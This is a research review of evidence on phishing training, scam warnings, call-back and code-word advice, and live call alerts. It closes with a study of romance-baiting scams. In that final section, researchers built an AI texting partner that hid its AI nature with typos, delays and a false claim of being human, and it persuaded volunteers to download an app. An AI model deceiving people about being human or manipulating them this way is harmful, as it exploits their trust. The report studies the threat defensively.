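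The 1.7 points are the programme's average effect on everyone, including people who never saw a lesson. Only staff who clicked saw one. About 10% clicked in the first month, and 56% had clicked at least once by the eighth. If about a third of the training groups had seen a lesson by a typical month, and the programme did nothing for the rest, the lesson's effect on those who saw it would be around five points. Across all staff, though, the employer still gets only the 1.7-point effect. The control group's error page may also have made a few people wonder what they had clicked, which would slightly shrink the measured gap.

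All staff also had to take an online security course every year. People who had finished it within the past month clicked about as often as people who were overdue, having last taken it more than a year earlier. For each extra 30 days since the course, the odds of clicking were multiplied by 0.998, a tiny decrease. If a recent course helped, the odds would have risen with time. Ho and colleagues conclude that the course gave no significant protection. That is the most likely explanation, but everyone had taken the course, so the comparison could detect a benefit that fades but not one that lasts.

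### Seconds on the page

Part of the explanation is that staff didn't read the lessons. Depending on the lesson, 37% to 51% of visits to the training page lasted zero seconds, though in some cases the browser may have blocked the timer. More than three-quarters of visits lasted under a minute, and staff completed only 24% of the lessons. Boredom with repeated lessons doesn't seem to be the reason, since people completed 23% of their first lessons and 24% of later ones.

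Staff who had completed at least one interactive exercise had 19% lower odds of clicking later than staff who had been shown one but hadn't finished it. Completing a page of tips was not associated with lower odds, and each additional page completed was associated with 18.5% higher odds.

The exercises may not be why the people who finished them were safer, because people who finish an optional security exercise may be more careful to begin with. Ho and colleagues reply that careful people would also have finished the pages of tips, and those who did were no safer. But finishing a page of tips meant only scrolling down and pressing a button, while finishing an exercise meant answering every question, so the exercises could have picked out careful people better than the pages did. Ho and colleagues leave the question open, and only a trial that gets a random half of staff to finish the exercises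 could settle it.

### Other workplaces

An older and similarly large trial found that embedded training made employees more likely to fall for phishing. Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021), in *Phishing in Organizations*, worked with a company of more than 56,000 people in logistics, finance, transport and IT. Between July 2019 and October 2020, the company sent eight fake emails to each of 14,733 employees, and a random half of them saw a training page if they fell for one. The training half clicked 3,593 times (roughly 6.1% of emails), compared with 3,087 times (5.2%) for the other half. They were also 27% more likely to go further after clicking, for example by entering a password.

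Lain and colleagues suspect that the page reassured people. Among questionnaire respondents who remembered seeing it, 43% agreed that it had made them feel safe, and 40% agreed that the company was protecting them from bad emails. Only 151 people completed the questionnaire, so this is weak evidence at best.

A warning banner did much better. The company put a short warning at the top of the fake emails for a third of the staff, a detailed warning for another third, and none for the rest. Staff clicked on about 10.1% of the emails with no warning, 3.6% with the short one and 3.3% with the detailed one. But the banner appeared only on the fakes, so employees could have learned that it meant a test. In ordinary use it would also appear on some genuine emails, and people might come to ignore it.

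None of these trials counted genuine emails that staff wrongly ignored, so training may only have made people more suspicious, as with the Innovatech warnings.

Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, trained people before the test instead of after a mistake. At an American financial technology firm, 6,023 employees watched lecture videos and took a quiz, and 6,026 did the same and then practised on sample phishing emails. A control group of 462 had no training until the study was over. Everyone then received one fake email within three months, and 10.5% of trained staff clicked, compared with 9.8% of untrained staff.

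The title is stronger than the data support. About 45 people in the small control group clicked, so the true effect of training could be anywhere from lowering the click rate by about two percentage points to raising it by three and a half. The 1.7-point benefit from the hospital trial falls within that range. Rozema and Davis also had security staff rate the difficulty of each email on a scale from NIST, the American standards agency, based on the number of visible mistakes and how well the message fits the recipient's job. Employees clicked on 7.0% of the easy emails, 8.7% of the medium ones and 15.0% of the hard ones.

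Training seemed to help more with hard emails than with easy ones, by nine or ten points. Rozema and Davis don't accept this as a real effect, although the pattern would arise by chance only about 1.4% of the time if training worked equally well at every level of difficulty. Caution is still reasonable, because the comparison depends on fewer than 200 untrained people who received a hard email. The possible effect deserves another trial, because language models write without the spelling mistakes that make a phishing email easy to spot.

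Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026) followed 19,341 staff at an American university through 17 phishing training campaigns from 2016 to 2020 (*Breaking Bad Email Habits*). People who clicked on one fake email clicked on the next 20.0% of the time, compared with 9.3% for people who hadn't clicked. Either some people are always easier to fool, or clicking and seeing the lesson makes the next click more likely. Depending on the method, they attribute between 1.4 and 7.1 points of the 10.7-point gap to the click and lesson. They conclude that most repeat clicking happens because some people are easier to fool, which holds at the low end of that range but not at the high end.

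They also compared lesson pages. The habit of clicking largely disappeared after pages that explained how an email had played on the reader's feelings or urged the reader to report such emails. It grew slightly stronger after pages that marked the telltale signs in the email, a perceptual form of training. But each page was paired with only one email, and with 17 such pairs it is hard to separate the effect of the page from that of the email.

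### Why other studies find bigger gains

Reviews that pool many studies are more encouraging. *Assessing the effect of cybersecurity training on end-users* (Prümmer, van Steen and van den Berg, 2024) combined 69 studies and found an average effect of d = 0.75. Unlike d′, d is the gap between the trained and untrained averages in standard deviations, and researchers usually call 0.8 large. *How effective are social engineering interventions* (Bullee and Junger, 2020) pooled 19 studies with 23,146 people. Some kinds of training worked very well and others not at all, and intensive training with a narrow focus did best. Koning and Bullee describe the average effect in a meta-analysis of that size as medium.

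Most of the gap between these reviews and the workplace trials comes from what the studies measured. Prümmer and colleagues found an effect of 1.02 for knowledge and attitudes, which would put the typical trained person above about 85% of untrained people. For behaviour the effect was 0.36, with a margin of error from −0.09 to 0.80, so the average effect could be zero. According to the Leiden Security and Global Affairs Blog's *The way forward for cybersecurity training programs*, 48 of the studies measured outcomes such as knowledge, attitudes or intentions and 33 measured behaviour, some of them by asking people what they did. The hospital result, converted to the same scale, is about 0.06. People evidently learn the material but still click, perhaps because they are thinking about something else, such as their holidays, when the email arrives.

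Volunteers also spend longer on training. Ho and colleagues mention a laboratory study in which participants spent 15 minutes on it, while the staff in their own study typically spent a few seconds.

Training results also depend on how long after the lesson people are tested. Ho and colleagues cite studies in which quiz scores rose after training but returned to their starting level within four or five months, or in one case a single month. Many experiments test people immediately after training, as the one with the five-minute lesson on AI faces did. CREST's *Psychological manipulation* also concludes from experiments with staff that awareness training works only for a short time, and that repeating the same message doesn't fix this.

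Studies without an untrained group have a bigger problem, because a drop in clicks may come from a change of email rather than from training. If the hospital had sent its control group the holiday email in January and the Outlook email in June, the click rate would have fallen from 31.0% to 1.6%, and a manager could have reported a 95% improvement among untrained staff.

The best recent evidence in favour of training comes from *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues, 2025), which followed more than 1,300 employees of a European holding company through 2024. Anyone who fell for a fake email had to complete a short lesson before going back to work, and unsafe actions halved within six months. Tóth and colleagues designed this partly in response to Lain's study, in which the training page was optional. But the same rules applied to everybody at the company, so there was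 no comparison group. The share of recipients fooled also ranged from none to 36% depending on the email, so a change in the mix of emails could account for part of the fall. Other studies give little support for making lessons compulsory. The hospital's annual course was compulsory, and Ho and colleagues cite a follow-up trial by Lain's team, *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), as evidence that neither mandatory lessons nor rewards improve the results. In that trial, lessons reduced clicks slightly, but so did emails that merely warned of consequences for failing again, so lessons may work mostly by reminding people that phishing exists.

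Small studies are also more likely than big ones to find a large gain by chance, and large gains are easier to publish than null results, so a review of published papers will tend to overstate the benefit. In a poster from Rozema and Davis's project, on the website of Purdue University's security research centre (CERIAS, 2026), staff who did the practice exercises reported phishing 37% more often than untrained staff. In the full study, the reporting rates were 9.9% and 8.9%, a relative difference of 11% that was no longer statistically significant. It is unclear how much this kind of shrinkage would lower the pooled averages.

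### One email to 1,000 staff

Suppose an attacker sends one email to *n* employees, each of whom clicks with probability *p*. If they decide independently, the chance of at least one click is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

The table uses the hospital's average rates, 13.8% without training and 12.0% with it.

| Employees who receive the email | At least one click, untrained | At least one click, trained |
|---|---|---|
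| 1 | 13.8% | 12.0% |
| 10 | 77% | 72% |
| 100 | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |
| 1,000 | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

With 1,000 staff, the chance that nobody clicks is less than one in 10⁵⁵ in either case. Even with the weak Outlook email, which fooled 1.6% of the control group, the chance is only about one in 12 million. To give the company an even chance of no clicks, training would have to cut the individual click rate to 0.07%, or about one person in 1,440.

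Not every click lets an attacker in, but the result barely changes even if only one in ten does. The assumption that staff click independently of one another is more doubtful, because colleagues warn each other. These warnings would help most in an office where people talk, and they help trained and untrained staff alike.

Training reduces the number of people who click from about 138 to 120. That hardly matters to an organisation if one stolen password opens its network, because one of the remaining 120 clicks could be enough. But when each victim loses their own money, as people at home do, the same programme would spare about one victim in eight, which is worth having if it is cheap.

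Ho and colleagues suggest that organisations spend their money on technical defences that don't require anyone to recognise a fake, such as physical login keys and password managers that fill in a password only on the genuine site.

### Staff as an alarm

A large staff also helps the defender, because a company needs only one employee to raise the alarm. Lain and colleagues gave staff a button for reporting suspicious emails, which turned out to be the most useful part of their trial. On average, about 10% of reports arrived within five minutes of the email, and 30 to 40% within half an hour. They estimate that if an attacker targeted 100 people in a company of 1,000, between 8 and 25 would report the email, and one of them would very probably do so within five minutes.

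In the last five months, the button also exposed 252 large, real phishing campaigns comprising 28,830 emails. Staff kept reporting throughout the 15 months, and reported more if they were told they had been right. About 68% of their reports were accurate. A program checked every report first, leaving the IT department with roughly one and a half emails a day to check by hand.

In Rozema and Davis's study, the median report took 21 minutes, and only 9 of 17 emails were reported before anybody clicked on them. Training made no reliable difference to that. Reporting can still protect people who haven't opened the email yet, if somebody deletes it in time.

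### From the inbox to the telephone

All of these trials left out the scams that most resemble Del Mastro's call and the Arup meeting. Lain's company tried a fake email from the chief executive but cancelled it because it caused so much confusion. Rozema and Davis excluded family emergencies because they would distress people. The trials therefore tested notices from departments and services, and provide little evidence about impostors posing as someone the target knows.

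Email is also an easier test than a phone call. An employee can pass by doing nothing, and has time to think or ask a colleague. Someone on the phone has to respond while the caller waits, and the experiments with time limits found that people judge less well under pressure. If lessons about warning signs barely help people who have hours to decide, they probably help less on a live call.

Warnings worked much better in the Innovatech experiment, where they cut the share of people who gave away a secret by 43 points, about 25 times the gain at the hospital. The timing and narrow focus of the warnings seem likelier explanations than the use of the telephone, although people may pay more attention to a caller than to one of many emails. The Innovatech participants, who were playing a role, had been warned minutes earlier and told exactly what to protect. The hospital's lessons taught staff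 to spot fake emails, and a month or more passed before the next one, which usually used a different pretext. Both explanations fit what Bullee and Junger and CREST found.

To test that, researchers would have to stage a live attack on real employees some months after training. The closest study is *The persuasion and security awareness experiment*, in which Bullee, Montoya and colleagues sent 31 "offenders" to ask 118 employees in person for their office keys, and examined whether an awareness campaign made the employees less likely to comply. Nobody has run a trial with cloned voices on the hospital's scale.

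The email banner has no easy counterpart on the telephone either. Software can inspect an email before anyone reads it, but a warning about a phone call would have to come from a program that monitors the call as it happens. It may be more practical to put the reminder on the screen where an employee enters a new bank account, next to the payment controls that a company should have anyway.

Reporting might carry over to scam calls better than the lessons do, though a company can't remove a call the way it can delete a reported email from other employees' inboxes. Scammers often try several people at the same firm. The Arup scammers invited other employees to calls as well, and if one of those employees had reported a suspicious call within the hour, the finance department could have been on guard before most of the 15 transfers went out.

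## Warnings, games and code words for the public

Banks, charities and police forces have to warn people in advance and hope they remember the warning when a scammer rings, perhaps months later. They can't choose what people at home see on a screen and when, as employers can with their staff.

### Warning people who had already been caught

The best-known trial, by Scheibe and colleagues (2014), tested phone warnings with a fake scam call. It involved 895 people whom the US Postal Inspection Service had identified as fraud victims, according to *Do Awareness Campaigns Reduce Financial Fraud?* (Jensen, Gerlings and Ferwerda, 2024). Elderly volunteers from AARP rang them. They told some people about the kind of scam the researchers would later imitate, told others about a different kind, and talked to a control group about television. Two or four weeks later, a research assistant rang to say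 that they qualified for a federal stimulus grant and that, for a fee of $279, a company would help them apply. To go along with this, they only had to accept a package containing information and an invoice.

In the Stanford Center on Longevity's *Forewarning Reduces Fraud Susceptibility in Vulnerable Consumers*, both warnings made people less likely to accept the package without reservation. The warning about the same scam led more people to refuse outright, but it worked only on those who got the fake call two weeks later. The warning about a different scam still had an effect after four weeks, but it mainly increased "skeptical acceptance", in which people voiced doubts and took the package anyway.

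The longer-lasting warning was the weaker one, because a doubtful yes still lets a scammer ring again about the unpaid invoice. The FTC's *A Review of Scam Prevention Messaging Research* (2024), written by a committee of officials, companies and academics, treats the result as limited evidence that people remember the gist of a warning longer than its details. That may be right, but a warning about the exact scam also conveys the gist, so it's odd that it had worn off entirely by four weeks. With three messages and two delays, the trial had only about 150 people in each combination, so the pattern needs a second trial before anyone builds a campaign on it. The researchers also made no honest calls, so they couldn't tell whether the warnings put people off genuine offers too.

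Letters may work too. In a randomised trial, the Postal Inspection Service wrote to older people who had paid a mail scam, explaining that they had been scammed and that other scammers might now target them. Some also received five more mailings, two weeks apart. *A fraud awareness mail campaign* reports that the campaign significantly reduced repeat victimisation.

A message to the general public did much less. In September 2020 the Danish bank Spar Nord sent clients over 40 a short notice through its online banking portal. The bank asked them to hang up if a caller wanted personal information or the code to their national login, and then to call the bank on a number given in the notice. Jensen and colleagues compared 247 clients who became fraud victims in the six months before or after the notice with 1,200 who didn't, using younger clients as a comparison group to account for changes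 that affected everyone. They found no evidence in any of their statistical models that the notice had helped. The share of victims among the over-40s rose disproportionately after it went out, though possibly for other reasons.

This is the nearest thing to a real-world trial of "hang up and call back", because 149 of the 247 frauds took place by phone. But it tested whether a notice changes behaviour, not whether calling back works. Jensen and colleagues couldn't tell who had read the notice, or whether those people later hung up on a scammer. One of the bank's fraud experts also saw a problem with the message, since it's strange for a bank to tell people not to trust callers who say they are from a bank.

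The Postal Inspection Service wrote to people about money they had lost, while Spar Nord wrote to everyone about something that might happen. People tend to assume that general warnings are meant for somebody else. The FTC review cites a survey of 2,000 adults in which 83% thought others were more likely than they were to be scammed. It also cites an experiment on a payment platform in which users ignored warnings less often when the warnings seemed specific to them or their transaction.

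### A three-minute lesson

Lessons cost far less than phone calls from volunteers. Burke, Kieffer and colleagues (2021), in *Can Educational Interventions Reduce Susceptibility to Financial Fraud?*, gave 1,976 Americans either a three-minute video about investment fraud, the same information as text, or nothing. The lesson covered five sales techniques: promising huge returns, posing as an expert, claiming many others have already invested, creating urgency, and offering free gifts so that people feel obliged. Participants then rated, from 1 to 10, how likely they would be to invest in fraudulent offers taken from real scams and honest offers from a large brokerage.

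| | Fraudulent offers | Honest offers |
|---|---|---|
| Straight after, no lesson | 5.4 | 5.1 |
| Straight after, text | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| Straight after, video | 3.2 | 4.8 |
| Six months later, no lesson | 5.8 | 4.8 |
| Six months later, one lesson | 5.6–5.7 | 4.5–4.8 |
| Six months later, lesson and reminder | 5.2 | 4.6 |

Untrained people liked the frauds better than the honest offers, much as untrained viewers judged some AI faces real more often than photographs of real people. The lesson immediately reversed that preference. It also made people slightly warier of the honest offers, but their liking for those fell only a seventh to a quarter as much as their liking for the frauds.

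Six months later, the effect of a single lesson had disappeared. Half of the people who had taken the lesson were assigned to repeat it after three months, in the other format. That group still rated the frauds about 0.55 points lower than untrained people did, which is about a quarter of the original effect. Their interest in honest offers didn't differ significantly from anyone else's, but they still preferred the frauds to the honest offers.

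The FTC review concludes that the benefit lasts for three months "if, and only if" people get a reminder. The trial can't quite show this, because nobody tested people three months after a single lesson. People who got the reminder had taken two lessons instead of one, and their latest lesson was three months old instead of six. The reminder may have made the first lesson's effect last longer, or a recent lesson may work better than an old one. In either case, a campaign would have to keep repeating its lessons.

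The lesson also did least for the people who probably needed it most. Among the third of participants with the lowest scores on tests of reasoning and vocabulary, the reminder had almost no effect. Those who had only read the text rated a fraudulent investment about six percentage points less likely to lose money than untrained people did. Burke and colleagues point out that people with higher scores invest more, so helping them could still prevent large losses. But the older Americans who went along with the staged call had lower scam awareness and answered fewer financial questions correctly, and they are the people a public campaign most needs to reach.

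### Practising on weakened scams

Inoculation theory, which the psychologist William McGuire proposed in 1961, is based on an analogy with vaccines. People are shown a weak version of a manipulative argument, learn how it works, and should then resist the full-strength version. For scams, that means practising on simulated ones.

Robb and Wendel (2021) tested four online training programmes on more than 1,000 people. Only one worked, which had people judge simulated scam emails, according to the Center for Retirement Research's *People Can Spot a Scam After Seeing Fakes*. Alberts and colleagues modelled their experiment with students and older adults on that study but got a less encouraging result. Halfway through the test, a third of participants read a list of warning signs, such as misspellings and odd sender addresses, and another third got no lesson. The remaining third read the same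 list and then had to click on the signs in three scam emails before they could continue.

People who did the clicking exercise recognised 81% of the scams afterwards, up from 70%, but the share of genuine emails they accepted fell from 59% to 46%. On these pooled figures, their d′, a measure of how well they could tell scams from genuine emails, was about 0.75 before the exercise and 0.78 after it. They had become more suspicious but hardly any better at telling the two apart. Reading the list had a similar but smaller effect. The students who did the exercise changed most, and the older adults changed less but in the same direction.

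The two studies may disagree because they used different practice examples. Robb and Wendel's participants practised on both genuine emails and scams, whereas the exercise by Alberts and colleagues contained only scams, so clicking on something suspicious was always correct. People probably need to see both to learn to tell them apart.

The largest inoculation trial, reported in *ShieldUp!* (Roy, G and Mukherjee, 2025), had 3,000 participants in India. A third played a mobile game for about 15 minutes, making choices in simulated scams that became harder to recognise. After each scam, the game explained the trick, such as false authority or a small request that leads to a bigger one. Another third watched ordinary awareness videos and read safety tips for ten minutes, and the rest played Chrome's offline dinosaur game. Everyone sorted five scams and five honest offers before and after these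 activities.

The game improved scam recognition more than the videos did, and the improvement was still there 21 days later. Both also made people doubt some genuine offers, such as cashback and shopping discounts, but that distrust had gone after 21 days. If the skill really lasted while the suspicion faded, this is the best result of any of these lessons.

There are two reasons for caution. The researchers retested only the players and the people who had seen the videos, so nobody knows how the dinosaur group would have scored after three weeks. The later tests also reused the first test's storylines with a different appearance, so some participants may have remembered the answers. That could raise their scores on both scams and honest offers, which is the pattern the trial found.

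Lessons can increase trust instead of reducing it. *Navigating the Rise in Non-Institutional Digital Fraud* (Byrne, Putman and colleagues, 2024) reports a laboratory experiment with small businesses in Nigeria in which well-timed lessons increased trust in digital payment services. People who feel able to recognise an impostor may be more willing to deal with the real company.

### How soon the effect wears off

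The effect of warnings seems to fade fastest when the test is an unexpected phone call. In *Telephone-based social engineering attacks* (2016), Bullée, Montoya and colleagues phoned 48 researchers at the University of Twente in the Netherlands, told them that their computers were sending spam, and asked them to download and run a program to fix it. One or two weeks earlier, some had received a leaflet about scams and a staff card holder that read "Beware of scams. Verify all requests. Report all incidents."

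Of the 26 people who had no warning, 12 did what the caller asked, compared with 1 of the 11 warned a week earlier and 6 of the 11 warned two weeks earlier. People had to type in a number from the back of their staff card to start the download, so anyone who kept the card in its holder had the reminder in their hand.

These groups are very small. By an exact calculation, a gap as large as the one between the unwarned people and the one-week group would appear about 6% of the time even if the leaflet did nothing. Bullée and colleagues also counted anyone who couldn't remember the leaflet as unwarned. This moved the least attentive readers out of the warned groups and probably made the leaflet look more effective than it was. Even so, it had no visible effect after two weeks.

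| Training | Test | Last time it still worked | First time it didn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaflet and card holder, Bullée and colleagues | Unexpected call | 1 week | 2 weeks |
| Phone warning about the same scam, Scheibe and colleagues | Unexpected call | 2 weeks | 4 weeks |
| Phone warning about a different scam, Scheibe and colleagues | Unexpected call | 4 weeks | Not tested later |
| Game, Roy and colleagues | Sorting scams from honest offers | 3 weeks | Not tested later |
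| Staff programme, *An investigation of phishing awareness and education over time* | Sorting emails | 4 months | 6 months |
| One short lesson, Burke and colleagues | Rating investment offers | Same day | 6 months |

Researchers tested the staff programme on 409 employees. Its effect recovered when people got a new video or interactive examples, and the improvement then lasted at least another six months.

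The programmes differ in too many ways for a strict comparison, but a sorting test prompts people to use what they have learned, and a scammer's call doesn't. The tests that find lasting benefits may therefore show that people remember their training but overstate how well they would use it during a real scam.

### Knowing about a scam and thinking of it

In AARP's 2026 survey, 82% of adults recognised that a demand for gift cards to settle an urgent problem is a common scam, and 87% knew that fraud can happen to anyone. Yet 21% answered calls from strangers at least half the time, 10% replied to texts from unknown senders that often, and about half took online quizzes or surveys or downloaded free apps on social media.

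AARP's figures don't quite establish its view that people with these habits are taking risks despite knowing better. Someone can know about gift card scams and still not know whether to answer a call from an unknown number, which may be from a hospital. A stronger test would measure whether people who know a particular trick still fall for it.

*Effective forewarning requires central route processing* (Daiku, Kugihara and colleagues, 2020) cites a Japanese police survey in which 70.7% of scam victims already knew the method used on them, and 67.4% said that the possibility of a scam hadn't occurred to them at the time. Knowing the method may still protect people, depending on how many of the public know it. If 90% did, for example, those who knew it would have about a quarter of the risk of those who didn't. The second figure is more worrying, because it suggests that many victims had the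 knowledge and never used it.

Daiku and colleagues tested why that might happen. In what looked like an unrelated questionnaire, they gave some participants an invented warning that white letters on a black background make people gullible and that con artists exploit this. Participants then saw an advertisement for bottled water in white letters on black. Some were asked to read it carefully, and others had to do arithmetic at the same time.

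Among careful readers, those who had been warned rated the advertiser as more manipulative than those who hadn't, at 5.0 against 4.2 on a seven-point scale. Among people doing sums, the ratings were 4.5 and 4.4, a difference that could easily be chance. The warning also made careful readers less keen to buy the water, but not people doing sums. Nearly all the warned participants recognised the warning in a list afterwards, and about two-thirds could recall that it was something to beware of. The people doing sums therefore still had the information but made little use of it while they were busy.

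The experiment recorded opinions and intentions, and nobody had to pay any money. Still, it suggests that warnings are least likely to help on the calls where people need them most.

### Calling back and code words

Procedural training should work better when people are distracted, because following a fixed step is simpler than judging whether a caller is genuine. The usual steps are calling back on a known number and, if the caller claims to be a relative, asking for a code word. Kimberly Hyun, the marketing researcher whom Arshad interviewed, recommends a word that only the two people know.

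No published trial appears to have tested either step on people who believed that a relative was in danger. In 2024 the FTC review still listed as an open question whether people follow steps such as hanging up on telemarketers. The best evidence comes from AARP's 2003 experiments on telemarketing. People who had made up their own plan for ending a sales call were less responsive to a later fake pitch, but people told to imagine a man in a black ski mask at the door were not. In a second field test, people who were taught about scammers' tactics and the value of delaying a decision and checking were much less likely to engage with a later fraudulent offer. The trial couldn't show whether the advice to delay contributed.

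Without a proper trial, the best anyone can do is work out how each step would fail.

Code words probably fail most often because the target never asks for them. *In their own words*, a survey of Dutch fraud victims, found that 77.9% of the 393 who answered had noticed nothing to suggest a scam. Most of those who described how somebody could have prevented the fraud were victims of dishonest sellers, so the figure may not hold for phone calls. But Del Mastro also never doubted that she was hearing her daughter. A family that uses its code word only when something seems wrong will rarely use it. A better rule would be to ask for the word whenever a caller wants money or secrecy, whoever the caller seems to be, because a frightened parent can notice a demand for money without suspecting anything.

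People can also forget the word. A family may not need it until six years after agreeing on it, and these experiments suggest that memory for a single warning fades much sooner than that. A real daughter who has just crashed a car may forget it too. As an invented example, suppose she would remember it 80% of the time, an impostor would guess it or have stolen it 2% of the time, and her mother thinks the call is as likely to be real as fake. The right word raises the chance that the caller is her daughter to about 98%. A wrong answer lowers it only to about 17%, and most mothers wouldn't hang up at those odds. Any real chance of forgetting has this effect, so a family also needs to agree on what to do after a wrong answer. The obvious choice is to ring the daughter.

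A scammer can coax the code word out of the target. "Mum, I can't think, what was it?" sounds natural from a terrified person, and a loving parent will want to help. The target should ask for the word and never supply it or offer hints, because it is useless for checking identity once a caller has heard it.

Ringing back avoids most of these problems, since it requires no secret and no preparation beyond having the number. It fails when the target uses a number that the caller provided, as the Chicago participants did. It's also hard when the scammer insists on staying on the line, as Del Mastro's did, so the target needs a second phone or a second person. The relative may also not pick up. To a parent who has just heard about a kidnapping, that looks like confirmation, so a family should have other people to try, such as a colleague or flatmate.

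A second person may also help because someone who hasn't heard the sobbing can think more clearly. The FTC review cites research suggesting that having somebody to talk to helps. In *Intergenerational Support for Deepfake Scams Targeting Older Adults*, LaRubbio, Lanter and colleagues (2025) held focus groups with 37 people aged 65 and over and found that they often relied on trusted people to detect scams. But Del Mastro's husband knew about the call almost from the start and eventually sent money too, so the second person has to know that their job is to find Sarah.

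Researchers could test these steps without frightening anyone. They could recruit families who agree to receive a staged call at some point in the next year, give a random half of them a code word and a rule for when to ask for it, and then have a cloned voice ask for money because of a lost wallet. Real relatives would make the same request to other participants, to show how often people refuse genuine calls. Such a trial would measure fairly well how often people forget the code word or are coaxed out of asking for it, but it would reveal little about how they act in a panic, because the calls would not be frightening.

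### Alerts while the caller is talking

If people don't think of a warning when they need it, a phone could give them one during the call. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SCRIPTMIND*, trained a language model on 571 recorded Korean phone scams in which criminals posed as prosecutors. The model predicts what the scammer will say next, so the target can see the prediction come true.

They then played a scripted scam, in sound and text, to 98 people in three groups. One group had no help, another saw a single alert when the "prosecutor" asked for financial information, and the third saw the model's predictions at every stage. Participants rated their suspicion as the call went on.

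| Stage of the call | No alert | One alert | Prediction at each stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening, with news of a case | 5.1 | 5.4 | 5.6 |
| Claim that the listener is involved | 4.8 | 4.8 | 5.6 |
| Start of a "recorded investigation" | 4.1 | 3.9 | 4.6 |
| Request for financial information | 5.2 | 6.0 | 6.3 |
| Summons to an interview | 4.4 | 5.6 | 5.7 |

The groups differed significantly only in the last two stages. Kim and colleagues credit the predictions, but in those stages the group that got a single alert trailed the group that got predictions by only 0.3 points and then 0.1, gaps that chance could easily produce with about 33 people in each group. Getting a warning as the caller asked for something valuable probably mattered most.

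Participants knew from the start that the caller might be a scammer, so suspicion was already high in the opening. Nobody could lose anything, and the researchers recorded how suspicious people felt, not whether they would have hung up. They also didn't play a genuine prosecutor's call, so the alerts might have made people just as suspicious of a real one.

False alarms could be a serious problem. The model classified 98% of its test conversations correctly, and its mistakes imply that it flagged about 2% of the honest ones. In the earlier example of 100,000 calls with 100 impostors, it would catch 98 impostors and interrupt about 2,000 honest calls, so only about one alert in 21 would be right. Real results could be better or worse, because the honest conversations in the data were all police summonses, which are far more like the scam than a call from a dentist is. According to the FTC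 review, people stop noticing warnings that they see often, so someone who got 20 false alarms for every real one would learn to dismiss them. Limiting alerts to calls in which someone asks for money or a password would reduce the problem.

A scammer who is still on the line can also explain the alert away. Of a small group of scam victims interviewed for *Mental States*, 53% had seen a warning from the payment platform while paying. Many skipped it or took it for a general notice or a system fault. About 12% of all the victims asked the scammer what it meant. According to the FTC review, some Americans who paid scammers in gift cards had seen warning signs in the shop, but the scammers had coached them to ignore the signs.

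A scammer would find it harder to explain away an alert that gave the target something to do. According to research in the same review, warnings that interrupt people and force a decision work better than ones they can just close. A phone could pause the call and offer to ring the supposed caller from the owner's contacts. This would combine a timely prompt with a call-back, and a frightened person would not have to remember either. Kim and colleagues tested only whether alerts raise suspicion, so an experiment on this version would have to count how many people accept the offer.

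## A week of texting with an AI, and what AI persuasion tests show

Calling back and code words can protect a target when a scammer pretends to be a relative, a boss or a bank. In a romance-baiting scam, which often opens with a "wrong number" text, the scammer pretends to be a new friend. The trust cue is rapport, the feeling that somebody listens and cares. Calling back only reaches the scammer again, and a code word doesn't help because the scammer isn't impersonating anyone the target knows.

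### How the scam compounds work

For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, researchers interviewed 145 insiders from scam operations in Southeast Asia between 2022 and 2025. Of these, 115 were low-level workers, mostly trafficking survivors, and 30 were managers, money launderers, AI specialists and other senior staff. The researchers found them through charities, survivor networks and field contacts, so the interviews are better evidence of how the compounds organise the work than of how common each practice is.

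Workers approach strangers in bulk and soon ask about their job, family, daily schedule and investment experience. They drop anyone who has little money, replies rarely or keeps expressing doubts. They use scripts and an invented character to build a friendship or romance with the rest. One survivor played a successful woman in her thirties who worked in the beauty industry, because most men wouldn't ask for details and she wouldn't seem to be after their money. Once the target trusts the character, a senior specialist takes over and steers them to a fake trading site. Victims see large profits there and can often withdraw a small amount of real money. The specialist then presses them to put in more.

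In one operation in Myanmar with about 300 staff, 87% worked on finding and befriending targets. The researchers conclude that software could readily take over that share of scam labour. The figure comes from a single operation, but handing targets over to a specialist seems to be widespread, since 127 of the 145 insiders described it.

From late 2024 the researchers also asked about AI, and all 34 people they interviewed from then on said they used ChatGPT in their daily work. Workers use it to make rough drafts sound like an educated professional wrote them, translate messages, and write replies based on the whole chat. Some operations also use face-swapping software for short video calls meant to convince the target that the character is real. None of the insiders described a friendship that software ran from start to finish. They said the main obstacle was cost, because trafficked workers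 still cost less than AI access.

### Seven days on WhatsApp

The researchers then tested whether software could do the befriending. They enrolled 32 volunteers, mostly from a university community, and told them the study was about how people form relationships online. They asked each volunteer to text with two partners for a week, for at least 15 minutes a day with each. One partner was a university employee with six hours of training in scammers' methods, and the other was a program built on two language models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. Ten volunteers withdrew, leaving 22.

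The program's designers tried to hide that it was an AI. It wrote messages of 10 to 30 words, split longer ones into bursts, added typos, waited before answering, went offline at night and checked in after a long silence. Each day it received summaries of the previous days' chats so it could refer back to them. It played a 31-year-old software engineer from Mumbai or a 33-year-old social media consultant from Delhi, whichever was the opposite sex from the volunteer.

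The AI's agenda for the week followed scammers' playbooks. It began with light conversation, and on the fourth day its character fell ill, to win sympathy. On the fifth day it mentioned helping a friend improve a productivity app, and on the seventh it asked the volunteer to download and try the app. The human partner also ended the week by asking the volunteer to try a puzzle app. Both apps were harmless.

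Ten of the 22 volunteers (46%) did what the AI asked, and four (18%) did what the human asked. Volunteers gave the AI higher trust scores overall (p = 0.007, meaning chance alone would produce a gap this large less than once in a hundred tries). The clearest difference was in emotional trust, such as feeling able to confide in the partner. The gap in reliability, such as expecting the partner to keep promises, could have been due to chance. Volunteers sent 70 to 80% of their messages to the AI, and one called it "a very good listener".

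A few volunteers wondered whether they were texting with an AI. One asked whether the partner was using AI to answer, and believed the reply that he was typing between work projects. When the program forgot a volunteer's name, it apologized for being forgetful, and the volunteer accepted that. After the researchers revealed that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 volunteers picked the right one. The researchers attributed this to hindsight.

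### What 22 people can show

The trust result is the firmer of the two because each volunteer rated both partners. It shows that these volunteers trusted this program more than they trusted these university employees, who were texting as part of their ordinary work. Real scam workers have months of practice and face violence if they miss their quotas. They also already write with ChatGPT's help, so the study didn't test the comparison that matters for crime, which is between software alone and a person using software.

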